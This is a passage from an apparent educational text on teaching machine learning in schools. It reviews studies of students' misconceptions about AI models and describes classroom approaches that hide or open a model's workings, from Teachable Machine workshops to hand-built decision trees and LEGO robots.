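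| Running code | A programmer writes it | How the computer combines an input with the parameters |
| Learned function | Training fixes it | Every intermediate number, but seldom a reason |

Students can trace the training code. One step changed the message filter's weight for "free" from 0.8 to 0.671, which they can check with a calculator. Beginners at university can also write such code. *Teaching Neural Networks in Ten Weeks* (2026) describes a course in which first-year undergraduates create several types of neural network in one ten-week term.

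The running code is the program a phone or website uses after training. It prepares the input, multiplies, adds and outputs a label. Like the training code, it is written by hand and can have ordinary bugs. If it swaps the red and blue values of each pixel before passing a photo to the network, the classifier may do badly on ginger cats, and in that case the cause is a faulty line of code. It makes sense to rule out such a bug before collecting more photos.

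The learned function is the relationship between inputs and outputs that the parameters fix. In the running code for the staircase network, for example, the last line could be:

```python
y = h1 + w * h2
```

Changing w from −2 to −1 changes the network's rule from exclusive-or to "or" without changing the code, so a student can't tell from the code alone which rule the network follows.

A student can try all four combinations of two switches, but a photo classifier has far too many possible inputs to try them all. A computer could print every step for one photo, but the printout would show the student only what Cunningham and Guzdial call the behaviour of each part, not its function. The student could work out the loop's function from its behaviour because a programmer had written the lines to count something, but nobody had a purpose in mind for a particular weight in the classifier.

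### A mental model for the learned function

A student who can't trace the learned function still needs some way to predict it. For an image classifier, a useful mental model would include at least these beliefs:

1. The classifier is a fixed calculation until someone trains it again.
2. Training adjusted the calculation to fit the examples. The result may depend on anything that separated the labels in those examples, including things that nobody noticed.
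3. It will usually do better on photos that resemble its training examples than on photos that don't.
4. A high score for one photo is no guarantee. The only way to know how often the classifier is right is to test it, separately for each group that matters.
5. Training it again on different data can change its output for any photo.

A student with these beliefs can predict how a model will perform before testing it. If every training photo of a cup showed it on a wooden table and every photo of a pen showed it on white paper, the student should expect the model to have trouble recognizing a pen on a wooden table. Tedre and colleagues describe children whose mood recognizer became unreliable when they tried it in a place with a different background, which a student with these beliefs would have predicted. The student should also expect weak results for a group with few training examples,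 and would know to collect more of them.

The predictions are about tendencies, however. The student usually can't work out how the classifier will label a particular unfamiliar photo, which of several clues it relied on, or how much another 50 examples will help. For instance, someone who knew that the training photos of dumbbells also showed arms could have suspected, but not been sure, that the network had merged the two.

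"Resemble" is also vague, because the network can respond very differently to two photos that look alike to a person. Norman's test for a mental model was whether a person can run it. A student can run the rules for the loop on any message and get one answer. The beliefs about the classifier support only general predictions, much as knowing a city's climate lets a visitor predict that July will be warmer than January but not whether it will rain on the 14th.

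A neural network normally keeps only its parameters, not the photos it was trained on, so it can't compare each new photo with them as k-nearest neighbours does. A student who thinks it makes this comparison might expect the classifier to change when someone deletes the training photos. In *The machine learning effect*, a Raspberry Pi Foundation report on a seminar by Tedre and Henriikka Vartiainen, Jane Waite notes that visual tools for showing the inside of a network are still very complex, and calls for new ways to help learners form useful mental models. Researchers have used interviews and drawings to study what students actually believe.

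### How large the change is

Tedre and colleagues describe the move to machine learning as a paradigm shift. In the abstract of their article, they call for "abandoning the belief" that rule-based programming is a central building block of computational thinking. But in the article itself, they describe machine learning as "an addition, not a replacement", since real applications nearly always combine it with rule-based programming.

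Students also couldn't trace everything before, so the shift is smaller than it can seem. Shapiro and colleagues point out that beginners' assignments often rely on library functions, ready-made pieces of code that students use without fully understanding how they work. Sorva (2012), in a thesis on programming education, concludes that many students don't learn to read code. Line-by-line tracing suits short programs, and nobody uses it to understand a whole operating system.

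The documentation for Python's `split` describes what the function does with any text, precisely enough that a student can trace a program that calls it without looking inside. If the result is surprising, someone can open the function and find the reason. A cat classifier is also a closed box to the student, but its documentation isn't precise enough to use in a trace. It can include results on certain test photos, but not a rule for which photos the classifier will label correctly.

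The term "paradigm shift" also conflates two changes, from rules to data and from transparent models to opaque ones. Whyte and colleagues treated them separately in their review of 84 studies.

| What students worked with | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Only transparent, rule-based systems | 1 |
| Only transparent, data-driven work | 36 |
| Only opaque, data-driven models | 20 |
| Rules, then transparent data-driven work | 11 |
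| Transparent, then opaque data-driven work | 5 |
| Rules, then opaque data-driven models | 9 |
| Rules, transparent data-driven work and opaque models | 2 |

Only nine of the 84 studies took students straight from readable rules to an opaque model. In 54, students did some data-driven work that they could inspect, although much of this was plotting and interpreting data rather than training a model. None used an opaque rule-based system, such as a hand-written program too large to follow. Their absence is unsurprising in a review of data literacy, but students who see only short programs and large neural networks could easily conclude that rules always make a system readable.

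Several educators want to keep rule-based programming as the foundation. A reader of Waite's article argued that schools must teach it first because people build machine learning systems with it, and Waite agreed that it would remain the mainstay. This argument works for the code that trains and runs a model, but it is weaker for the learned function, since knowing how to write a loop doesn't help a student guess why black cats are a problem.

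Kafai and Grover, who want students to learn both kinds of computational thinking, give another reason. Programmers can now ask an AI system to write code, but someone still has to check that the code does its job, and Kafai and Grover consider checking code more demanding than writing it. A student who can trace a loop can begin checking the code that way.

Lessons can move gradually from one kind to the other. Kafai and Grover describe lessons by Broll and Grover in which students explore a dataset and write a decision tree by hand. The students then put together pieces of code that train a tree from the data, and they measure its accuracy. Both trees are readable, so students can compare their own rules with the trained ones before they work with a model whose rules nobody can read.

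## What students believe is inside a model

Students who have never had a lesson on machine learning still have ideas about how it works. Marx, Witt and Leonhardt (2024), in *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning*, interviewed five students about face recognition and ChatGPT and sorted their mistaken ideas into six types. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner (2026), in *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*, compiled a slightly different six from the wider literature:

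- Developers programmed the model's behaviour.
- The model stores its training data and looks things up in it.
- Its results are exact.
- It keeps learning while people use it.
- It finds its own data.
- More data always makes it better.

All six beliefs are wrong about a simple image classifier that is trained once and not changed afterwards, such as Ellis's cup-and-pen classifier. But most of the products students use combine a learned model with hand-written code, search tools and saved files, and each belief is sometimes partly true of those products.

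### Programmed behaviour

For *Exploring Students' Preinstructional Mental Models of Machine Learning*, Marx, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight German students, six of them in eighth grade, for about an hour each. The students first tried ChatGPT and a phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face. One speculated that developers had given ChatGPT some handcrafted grammar rules and vocabulary to start with.

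For *Exploring middle school students' common naive conceptions of Artificial Intelligence concepts*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 American middle schoolers at a five-day summer camp. Some thought people had made AI smart from the start, and one listed among AI's strengths that it "doesn't need to learn most of the time". Students with programming experience can have such ideas too. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students why chatbots make things up, and one blamed errors in the code.

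A student who believes this will also expect the developers to be able to explain any output. In *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, Bahr (2026) lists that expectation as a separate, persistent misunderstanding.

Nobody writes grammar rules for a language model, but companies do add hand-written rules to the finished product. The learned message filter could have one too:

```python
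def is_junk_from(sender, message, contacts):
    if sender in contacts:
        return False
    return junk_probability(message) > 0.5
```

This program may let through junk from a friend's hacked account because of a rule that a programmer wrote and can change. But if it blocks a stranger's genuine invitation, the reason is in the weights behind `junk_probability`.

Companies usually put written instructions in front of the text a user sends to a chatbot, for example to refuse certain requests. A person wrote the instructions, but the model's parameters determine what it does with them, and sometimes it doesn't follow them. So "someone programmed it to refuse" is true if a separate filter produced the refusal, half true if an instruction did, and false if training did.

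### Stored examples

Most of the eight German students assumed that an AI system keeps its training data and compares each new input with it. One of the computer engineering students wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Many others in that group described a chatbot as searching a database and inventing an answer when it finds none.

In *Preservice Teachers' Mechanistic Reasoning about Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Farris and Kim (2022) asked 23 trainee teachers to explain *Quick, Draw!*, a Google game in which the computer guesses what a player is drawing. At first, many suggested that the computer compares the drawing with pictures on the web. After two workshops, the better answers mentioned key features of the drawing but still described them as part of a large database of past games.

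A typical image classifier is too small to work this way. A MobileNet network with 2.3 million parameters takes up about 9 megabytes, at four bytes per parameter. Google trained MobileNet on about 1.3 million images from the ImageNet collection, so the file has room for about seven bytes per training image, which is enough to store a seven-letter word but not a photo.

Models can still memorize some of their training data. A language model may reproduce a famous poem word for word, especially if the poem occurred many times in the training text. The small addition network memorized its training examples before it developed a general method. In both cases, the network's parameters produce the memorized output along with everything else the network does. There is no separate copy that someone could open, and deleting the training files after training would not remove what the network memorized.

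Some learning algorithms do look things up, such as k-nearest neighbours, which stores every example by design. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner also report that Mühling and Große-Bölting (2023) found the storage conception when they studied secondary students' ideas with Hexapawn, a miniature chess game. In the classic paper version of a Hexapawn machine, a matchbox for each position holds the moves the machine may still make, and players remove a move that led to a loss. This machine looks up its moves in a stored table, though the table doesn't record past games.

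Face unlocking, one of the two examples the German researchers used, is harder to classify. When the owner sets up the phone, a trained network turns images of their face into a list of numbers, which the phone saves. When someone tries to unlock the phone, the network turns a new image into another list, and the phone measures the distance between the two. Real lists are much longer, but suppose the saved one is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). A new image of the owner might give (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), a distance of 0.14, and a stranger's face might give (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), a distance of 1.07. With a limit of 0.5, the phone would unlock for the owner but not for the stranger.

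A student is right to say that the phone compares the face with something it has saved, but would be wrong to think the saved item is training data. The network learned to turn faces into numbers by training on other people's photos, which are not on the phone.

### Exact results

Several children at the summer camp thought AI made hardly any mistakes. One wrote that "there are almost no errors" in its data processing. Others thought it was impartial because it has no feelings.

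"Exact" can mean that a result is repeatable or that it is correct. The learned message filter gives the pizza message a junk probability of 0.65 every time, so its result is repeatable but wrong. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner describe machine learning as "probabilistic and non-deterministic", which conflates two properties. A classifier can output a probability without any randomness in the calculation. Chatbots usually add randomness when the program picks each token.

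One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students checked answers by seeing whether they varied, reasoning that a model whose answer changes every time is probably guessing. That is sensible, but a consistent answer can still be false. If a model gives the same false date with a probability of 95% each time it is asked, it will give that date in all of ten separate conversations about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Other students asked the chatbot how confident it was. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a mistaken account of how it adds, which is a reason not to rely on what a chatbot says about its own confidence.

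A learned model can also be right almost without exception, as the addition network was, but an exact-looking number is no evidence of this.

### Learning in use

One of the eight German students described AI as always learning and striving to improve itself. Marx, Witt and Leonhardt found two versions of this idea: that the model keeps learning by itself, and that its users train it.

In spring 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Mertala and Fagerlund surveyed 195 pupils aged 12 to 13 for *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twelve of them described AI as a machine with knowledge or intelligence installed in advance. One wrote that AI "is not learnt knowledge".

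Mertala and Fagerlund count this as a misconception, partly because many applications improve when they receive new data. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner count continuous learning as a misconception because training normally ends before use begins. A student could therefore be judged wrong for holding either belief. The Finnish children were wrong about where the knowledge comes from, but right that it is already in an ordinary classifier when someone starts using it.

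Suppose a student tells a chatbot she is vegetarian, and a week later it suggests a lentil curry without asking. In many products, this happens because a program saved a note such as "the user is vegetarian" and added it to the text the model received in the new conversation. Although the model seems to have learned, its parameters haven't changed. Other users' recipes are unaffected, and deleting the note removes the effect. Within a single conversation, no note is needed because the program sends the model the earlier messages again with each new one.

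The company might also use the conversation to train its next model. That would change parameters and could affect every user, but only after the new model replaced the old one. Some phones update the saved list of numbers as the owner's face changes, while the face recognition network stays the same. To predict how any of these systems will behave, a student has to know whether a change is in the input, a saved record or the parameters.

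### Finding its own data

The student who imagined handcrafted grammar rules thought that ChatGPT had then searched the Internet by itself for more vocabulary. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) found related ideas among 162 first-year students at a Finnish university, who explained in writing why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Some thought the model had searched the web badly, and others thought it had found results in English and mistranslated them into Finnish. Such misconceptions appeared 37 times in the students' answers before they trained a small language model themselves, and 10 times afterward.

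Many chatbots now do search the web. The model outputs a search request, an ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. If the results are poor, a student who explains a wrong answer by saying "it searched badly" may be right. From that explanation alone, a researcher can't tell whether the student knows the chatbot uses a search tool or mistakenly thinks the language model itself works by searching.

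Programs called web crawlers automatically gather much of the text used for training, and a game-playing program can produce its own examples by playing against itself. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner say the correct view is that developers either collect the data or define what to gather, and remain responsible for selecting it. They are right about responsibility, but their description of the work is a little too simple, because developers also use models to filter training text and even to write it.

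### More data

At the summer camp, teams trained programs to play noughts and crosses by playing games against them, and then held a tournament. Some teams clicked squares at random to supply more games. The winning team paid attention to the quality of its games as well as their number. In another activity, the children were supposed to survey people and train a model to predict careers from the answers, but some invented answers or copied and pasted them. Bahr lists "More data is always better" among the most persistent misunderstandings.

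More data usually helps if it resembles the data the model will be used on. Suppose half of all junk messages in a year mention prizes, but a class collects its junk only in December, when 80% do. The class would estimate about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points with 100 messages and 0.8 with 10,000. The larger collection makes the estimate more precise, but it is still about 30 points too high. A few hundred messages from other months would improve the estimate more.

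Whether "more data" is a good answer also depends on the model. After training their own small models, some of Pope and Tedre's students blamed strange output on too little training data. That is often correct for a model trained for a few minutes in a browser. But adding a thousand photos of ginger cats might not help the classifier that confuses black cats with dogs.

### Persons, programs and products

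Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner propose that students get these ideas mainly from treating the machine as a person or from expecting it to behave like a hand-written program. The first would explain why students think models keep learning and look for their own information, since people do both. The second would explain why they think a model's behaviour is programmed and its results are exact. The belief that models store data fits either source, because people remember things and computers save files. The belief in more data doesn't follow clearly from either.

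Studies often find that students describe AI in human terms. This was the most common misconception in Mertala and Fagerlund's survey, held by 35 of the 195 children. One wrote that robots can think, and another that AI can have its own emotions. *Myths, Mis- and Preconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found the same tendency across the literature. Voice assistants' joking replies about having feelings encourage it. *Testing, Socializing, Exploring* (Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues, 2024) found, in focus groups with 24 middle schoolers, that some tested ChatGPT, some socialized with it and some explored topics that interested them.

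The evidence that students carry ideas over from programming is weaker. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner report that Hitron and colleagues (2019) saw students fall back on familiar programming ideas when they could not explain a machine learning system. But Baldoni and colleagues (2024) gave Italian fifth and sixth graders a robotics course based on ordinary programming, and the children's ideas about AI did not change significantly. If programming experience produced these misconceptions, the course might have strengthened them, though one course may be too little to tell.

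Experience with computers seems to affect how people interpret a chatbot's mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people with a computer science background treated nonsensical replies as errors and carried on, while novices saw them as the model's own acts and found them uncanny. The experts' habit is healthier, but it can lead them to mistakenly look for a bug in the code.

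Language can also shape what students believe. The Finnish word for a computer, *tietokone*, literally means "knowledge machine", which may be why some children thought of AI as installed knowledge. The word for AI, *tekoäly*, begins with *teko*, which can also mean an act. Ten of the 195 children wrote about people making quick decisions, thinking before they act or pretending to know things, rather than about a technology.

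The products are probably another source of these beliefs. A student whose chatbot remembers her diet and links to web pages has good reason to think it learns and searches the web. A teacher who tells her it does neither is partly wrong and contradicts what she has seen.

### What interviews and questionnaires can show

An interviewer can ask what a student means by "it compares the pictures" and find out whether the student thinks the model stores photos. This makes interviews good for discovering ideas that researchers had not thought to ask about. But interviews with five or eight students can't show how common an idea is. And a student who has never wondered how a phone recognizes a face may invent a theory on the spot because the interviewer expects an answer.

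Surveys reach more people but allow no follow-up questions. Only 12 of the Finnish children wrote about pre-installed knowledge, and others may have believed in it without writing it down. Thirty-two said they didn't know or couldn't explain, both when asked what AI means and when asked how it works. Only 18.4% rated their knowledge of AI as 4 or 5 out of 5, so many of the misconceptions may be guesses rather than settled beliefs. Another 39% chose the middle of the scale, which some may have used to mean "no opinion".

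The wording of a question can also supply part of the answer. Mertala and Fagerlund criticize a Finnish study that had children write about how one could teach a computer, because the task implies that computers can be taught. Farris and Kim had their trainee teachers complete a sentence beginning "I think the program guesses the doodles by", and acknowledge that the prompts partly shaped the explanations.

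Multiple-choice tests are easier to compare, but a student who guesses on true-or-false statements gets about half of them right. The tests also need a correct answer key, and correct answers can change. "The chatbot searches the Internet" was false of ChatGPT when it first appeared and is now true of many chatbots. Bahr's article calls current flagship models "just stochastic parrots with good marketing", meaning that they repeat patterns from their data. That description is hard to reconcile with the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a student could be right to disagree with an answer key based on it.

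A student may also have more than one mental model of "AI". Bahr notes that the same person may hold contradictory beliefs in different contexts, and Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner ask about face recognition and text generation separately for this reason.

All these methods record what students say, and researchers have to infer students' mental models from that. Since people use mental models to make predictions, asking students for predictions is a more direct test. The questions below are about an image classifier that a class has trained and saved on a laptop.

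| Question | Prediction from the misconception | Better prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which line of code makes it mistake this cup for a pen? | There is a faulty line to find | Probably none, so check the training photos |
| If we delete the training photos, will it still work? | No, it has nothing to compare with | Yes |
| It gives "pen" a score of 99%. Could it be wrong? | No | Yes |
| If we show it 100 new cups without retraining, will it improve? | Yes, it learns from them | No |
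| If we disconnect the laptop from the Internet, will it still work? | No, it can't look anything up | Yes |
| If we add 500 more photos of the same cup, will it recognize other cups better? | Yes, because it has more data | Perhaps not at all |

A student can make a correct prediction from a wrong mental model, like the student who counted the passes of a loop from 1 and still got the right total. A student may correctly predict that the classifier will still work after its training photos are deleted, but think this is because the parameter file contains copies of them. A teacher would discover the mistake only by asking for the reason as well as the prediction.

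## Teaching with the inside closed or opened

Students who can't trace a learned model can still collect data for one, train it and test it. Most school lessons on machine learning have students do this without looking inside the model. This is a form of black-boxing, deliberately hiding a mechanism so that learners can focus on something else.

Every computing lesson treats some part of the system as a black box. A class that traces a Python loop, for example, ignores the processor that runs it. Tedre and colleagues argue that choosing where to put the black boxes means choosing what children can explore and what they will not learn about. The choice can change over time, so that children train models early on and study how they work much later.

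Black-boxing differs from opacity because a teacher can undo it. A teacher who hides gradient descent from students can explain it later, but nobody can yet explain what all the parameters of a large network do.

### What a lesson can hide

A machine learning lesson can open or close at least four levels.

| Level | What students can learn if it is open |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Which examples the model learned from, and who chose and labelled them |
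| Workflow | That people collect data, train, test and use a model in separate steps |
| Learning algorithm | How an example changes the model |
| Parameters | What the finished model computes from an input, and why |

Google's Teachable Machine shows students the data and the workflow but hides the other two levels. Ellis's cup-and-pen classifier also shows them the learning algorithm, because they can read its training code. Students can see all four levels in a small decision tree, but normally none of them in a finished chatbot.

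*Unpacking Approaches to Learning and Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Education* (Morales-Navarro and Kafai, 2024) reviewed 72 studies of school activities and sorted them by whether students worked with data, learned how algorithms work, or did both. Forty used data-driven teaching, in which students build datasets and train and test models without learning how the learning algorithm works. Seven explained the algorithms and gave students ready-made data. The other 25 combined the two approaches, but ten of these mostly followed one and added only "sprinkles" of the other, such as a short lecture or video.

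Data-driven activities reached children of all ages, with two projects in early childhood. All seven algorithm-driven studies involved secondary school students, several of whom needed some Python. One of the courses lasted 450 hours.

Even data-driven lessons often leave part of the workflow closed to students. In most, students tested a model by showing it new examples one at a time, and only a few projects had them prepare a separate test set. Holding a black cat up to the camera may reveal a mistake, but students need a test set to find out that the classifier gets half of all black cats wrong.

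### Reasons to hide and reasons to open

Morales-Navarro and Kafai draw on Hmelo and Guzdial, who distinguished two kinds of support for learners. Black-box support lets a learner complete a task that would otherwise be too hard, such as training an image classifier without calculus, and this is the main reason to hide the algorithm. Glass-box support lets the learner look inside, and the teacher gradually withdraws the support. Which one to use depends on the goal of the lesson. Opening everything at once can overwhelm beginners, and opening the parameters of a large network would only show them millions of unlabelled numbers.

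According to Tedre and colleagues, the more accessible a tool is for novices, the more of the mechanism it has to hide, and the less novices learn about it. *Parse*, a set of classroom activities that need no computer, starts from a similar complaint, that many lessons in which students train models do not help them understand how the models learn.

When a model is a closed box, students also form their own theories of how it works, for instance that it stores its training photos and looks through them. Supporters of opening the box want to give students a better theory before their own becomes fixed. *Beyond Black-Boxes* (Broll and Grover, 2023) quotes the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that teachers can teach any subject to any child in some "intellectually honest form".

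Whether to open the learning algorithm depends on what students need to know to predict what a model will do. They can learn most of what is useful about a classifier from the data and the workflow alone, for instance that only testing shows how often it is right. It is harder to show them this way that training adjusts a calculation instead of storing the examples. If that idea matters, teachers have a reason to open the algorithm.

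Researchers have begun to study directly whether lessons should show students how models work inside. *Should we open the Black Box?* (Ferraioli and Lehner, 2026) investigates transparency in school machine learning lessons, and *A Mental Leap* (Lehner, 2024) examines the impact of teaching the mathematics behind the techniques.

### Children who trained a gesture recognizer

In *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?*, Hitron, Orlev and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the workflow children need to see. They gave 30 children aged 10 to 13 a stick with a motion sensor, connected to software that could learn to recognize gestures. One group recorded and labelled gestures, tested the result and went back to improve it. A second group only recorded and labelled gestures, without finding out how well the recognizer worked. A third group only tested a recognizer that the researchers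 had trained.

The children who did both had to train the stick to recognize stillness, then a circle, then a circle and a square. The software always picks one of the classes it has, so a stick trained only on circles would classify every movement as a circle. The researchers didn't explain this, so the children had to work out for themselves that they also needed examples of other movements.

Before and after the activity, each child explained how a recognizer for tennis strokes worked, and how a smart speaker or a self-driving car recognized things. The researchers counted how many children mentioned each of three ideas about training data. These are the counts for the ten children who both labelled and tested:

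| Idea | Tennis, before | Tennis, after | Speaker or car, before | Speaker or car, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It needs many examples | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| The examples must vary | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| It needs examples of other things | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In each of the other groups, no more than one child mentioned any of these ideas afterwards. The groups were small, but the difference is large. It also makes sense, because children who never see the recognizer fail have no reason to suspect that the examples were too few or too similar, and those who see it fail but can't change the examples can't find out why.

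Eight of the ten also thought of a realistic use for machine learning in their own lives, such as a supermarket till that recognizes broccoli without a barcode.

The black boxes in the paper's subtitle, "The Effect of Uncovering Black Boxes", are labelling and testing. The learning algorithm and the choice of sensor signals stayed hidden from everyone. The experiment is therefore good evidence for letting students go through the whole cycle of labelling and testing, but it didn't test whether they should also see how the algorithm works.

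Its scoring wouldn't have detected a wrong idea about the algorithm either. One child explained that a car compares what it sees with a huge database of photos, and Hitron and colleagues accepted this as accurate. Other researchers would count it as the misconception that models store their training data. The child's idea is closer to the truth for the gesture software, which compares one sequence of movements with another.

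### A three-hour workshop and its test

Marx and colleagues gave 83 German ninth-graders a three-hour workshop that left the algorithm unexplained until near the end. The students' task was to build an art-recognition app for an imaginary museum. Working in pairs, they photographed 3D-printed figurines with webcams and trained a classifier in Teachable Machine. They tested it on prepared photos with other backgrounds and camera angles, calculated its accuracy, improved their data and trained it again. After they put the model into a simulated app, the teacher demonstrated how a decision tree works, and the students played a game about one.

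The students took the same concept inventory before and after. In this kind of test, the wrong answers are based on mistakes that students really make. The inventory covers seven ideas, each tested once for a phone that unlocks by face recognition and once for ChatGPT. In most questions, students mark each of several statements as true or false. One statement is correct, and the others are based on misconceptions found in earlier interviews and surveys.

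The mean score rose from 26.41 to 31.04 out of 51. Because students who start with high scores have less room to improve, the researchers also calculated the normalized gain, which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

G = (31.04 − 26.41) / (51 − 26.41) = 0.188

So the students covered about 19% of the distance to full marks, and by the usual convention anything below 30% is a low gain. Their starting point was low too, since guessing every answer would give a score of about 25. The students weren't necessarily guessing, because someone with firm but mistaken beliefs can get a similar total by being reliably right about some statements and wrong about others.

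The results for separate questions are more informative. The table gives the normalized gain wherever the change was statistically significant.

| Idea | Face recognition | Text generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model draws patterns from data and then no longer needs the data | No significant change | No significant change |
| Developers program the structure, and training sets the parameters | No significant change | No significant change |
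| Outputs are probabilities | No significant change | No significant change |
| Developers collect the data or define what to gather | No significant change | 0.517 |
| Good data matters as well as plenty of it | No significant change | No significant change |
| Developers have to test a model because they don't check its parameters directly | 0.305 | 0.383 |
| Training and use are separate phases | 0.283 | 0.359 |

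The students better understood the ideas they had acted out, such as testing a model and then putting it to use. Fewer believed afterwards that a model keeps learning while people use it. Their ideas about the inside of a model hardly changed, and the belief that it stores its training data persisted. The researchers had feared that a closed algorithm would strengthen that belief, but they found no sign of this.

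The lack of progress on data quality is surprising, because the students had spent much of the workshop improving their data. But the researchers corrected for running 14 significance tests, which makes small improvements easy to miss. The students may have learned something even though the change wasn't significant.

The students got worse on one point. After the workshop, fewer of them accepted the correct statement that ChatGPT "generates text using rules it has learned itself". Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop emphasized developers' decisions so much that students underestimated the model's role. The wording may also have misled some students, who had just learned that a model doesn't go on learning by itself and may have thought the statement claimed the opposite. Interviews could show which explanation is right.

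It is also odd that most of the improvement concerned text generation, even though the students had worked only with images. The researchers see this as a sign that students find it hard to apply what they learn in Teachable Machine to everyday products. Face unlocking may also be a difficult case, because the phone does save something about its owner's face.

### What a control group would add

All 83 students attended the workshop, so there was no control group to show how much scores would have risen without it. Students may do better the second time they take a test because they remember the questions or have thought about them since. Retaking the test could explain part of the total gain, but probably not all of it, because it should have helped with all seven ideas, and the clear gains were in those the workshop had rehearsed.

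A group that only took the test twice would settle that question. To find out whether teachers should open the algorithm, researchers would need a comparison group whose workshop was the same length but spent more time on how a model learns. Marx and colleagues conclude that data-driven teaching isn't enough to correct misconceptions about the inside of a model. Their results fit that conclusion, but three hours may have been too short, as they acknowledge, or these beliefs may resist any kind of teaching. The workshop did include a look inside one model, a decision tree, and it produced no measurable improvement. That may be because the demonstration was brief, so the result may not apply to opening models in general.

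### Jumps and bridges

The order in which students meet different systems may also matter. In their review of 84 studies, Whyte and colleagues divide systems into four quadrants, according to whether they are based on rules or data and whether they are transparent or opaque. A system counts as transparent if its design lets learners see how it works, and as opaque if they would need an additional method to explain it. A sequence of lessons can be described by which quadrants it covers and in what order.

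In 57 of the studies, students stayed in one quadrant. In the nine studies that jumped from readable rules to an opaque model, students might program rules in Scratch and then train an image classifier. Whyte and colleagues worry that students who make this jump will expect a trained model's output to be as certain as a program's. The jump also changes two things at once, so students can't tell which one made the model hard to read.

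Only two studies, one by Napierala and colleagues and the other Broll and Grover's curriculum, led students in stages from simple models to more complex ones. In the first, children looked through pictures of leaves for features that distinguish them, wrote a decision tree by hand, and then discussed the principles and limits of Seek, an app that identifies leaves.

The review counts these paths but doesn't compare what students learned on them or recommend one as the best. The case for bridges is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about what confuses students than on results.

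### Trees, slopes and robots

Teachers can open a model completely by having students build a decision tree from data cards. Marx and colleagues took their demonstration from teaching materials by Fleischer, Podworny and Biehler, who use such cards to introduce machine learning in middle school. Suppose ten cards describe ten messages, six of them junk. Asking "Does it mention a meeting?" produces a pile of three genuine messages and a pile with the six junk messages and one genuine one. If each message gets its pile's majority label, one message is mislabeled. Asking "Does it mention a prize?" produces a pile of four junk messages and a pile with two junk and four genuine ones, so two messages are mislabeled. The class therefore starts with the question about meetings.

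It then looks for a question to split the mixed pile, and finds that the one genuine message in it came from a known sender. Asking about known senders removes the last mistake. The students have now carried out a learning algorithm by hand: try every question, count the mistakes, keep the best question and repeat for each pile. They can also see that the question about senders depends on a single card, and that ten fresh cards might show it doesn't help.

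Broll and Grover go further, with a series of projects about online security for high school students. After writing rules and building decision trees to detect automated Twitter accounts, students play a game called Find the Minimum, which introduces gradient descent without calculus. The computer hides a curve, and the player looks for its lowest point by clicking. Each click shows an arrow with the slope of the curve there. For example, if the hidden curve is y = (x − 3)², the slope is −4 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 4. The curve falls to the right at x = 1 and to the left at x = 4, so the player searches between them.

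In the next project, students train a model to tell people from bots by how they move the mouse. They reduce each movement to two numbers, such as its length and average speed, and the program learns a weight for each, called an "importance number", so the model works much like the learned message filter. Later the students train one model to produce fake data points and another to detect them.

Students can choose how deeply to go into the code. They can follow an outline in plain language, put ready-made blocks for the main steps in order, or build each step from smaller blocks. In *Beyond Black-Boxing*, Broll, Grover and Babb (2022) say they believe students gain an intuition for the technique at every level, but they leave testing this to a later study. The evidence in *Beyond Black-Boxes* comes from six teachers who completed surveys before and after a 15-hour workshop. Their average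 comfort with AI topics rose from 2.7 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. This suggests that teachers can learn the material, which they need to do before students can learn it.

*Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (Sydora, Er and Muehlebach, 2026) describes three robots, each with an algorithm that students can watch at work. One measures the colour and length of fruit and uses k-nearest neighbours to tell apples from bananas. Students measure an orange, which the robot can only classify as an apple or a banana, and then mislabel some fruit on purpose to see how the boundary between the classes shifts. Another throws a table tennis ball, and students fit a straight line to find the motor speed for a given distance.

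The last robot crawls by moving an arm between four positions. It keeps a table with one number for each move from each position, and raises that number when the move carries it forward, so every number has a plain meaning. At first the robot settles on a poor way of crawling because it counts only the immediate reward of each move. When the students switch on a setting that also counts later rewards, it learns moves whose rewards come only later.

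Fourteen of the 23 students who took this two-day course rated their own knowledge before and after. Their average rating for k-nearest neighbours rose from 1.25 to 3.23 on a five-point scale, where 3 means having heard something about a topic without really understanding it and 4 means having a bit of intuition for it. The improvement is large, but the average student still claimed only a weak grasp. Sydora and colleagues call for objective tests, including tests of whether students can use the ideas elsewhere.

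### Small networks and small language models

A single artificial neuron is simple enough to work out on paper. Morales-Navarro and Kafai describe a course by Shamir and Levin in which students simulated one by designing a logic gate, a device that combines on-off signals. For example, a neuron could take two switches as inputs, each with a weight of 1, and turn on a light when the weighted sum plus a bias is above zero. With a bias of −1.5, the light turns on only when both switches are up. With a bias of −0.5, one switch is enough. A class could then look for weights and a bias that turn the light on when exactly one switch is up. The students would fail, because a single neuron can't do this, and they could learn from that why networks have layers.

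*LUCY-learn* (Millar and Blackwell, 2025) is another bridge in Whyte and colleagues' sense. It uses an app that classifies satellite images to lead students from hand-written rules to neural networks. The simplest of the app's four classifiers uses fixed ranges of colour. It labels a picture of a river "forest" because the picture has more green pixels from the banks than blue pixels from the water, which students can see in a chart. Students then train a classifier that learns the colours from examples, and finally try two neural networks that respond to shapes and textures.

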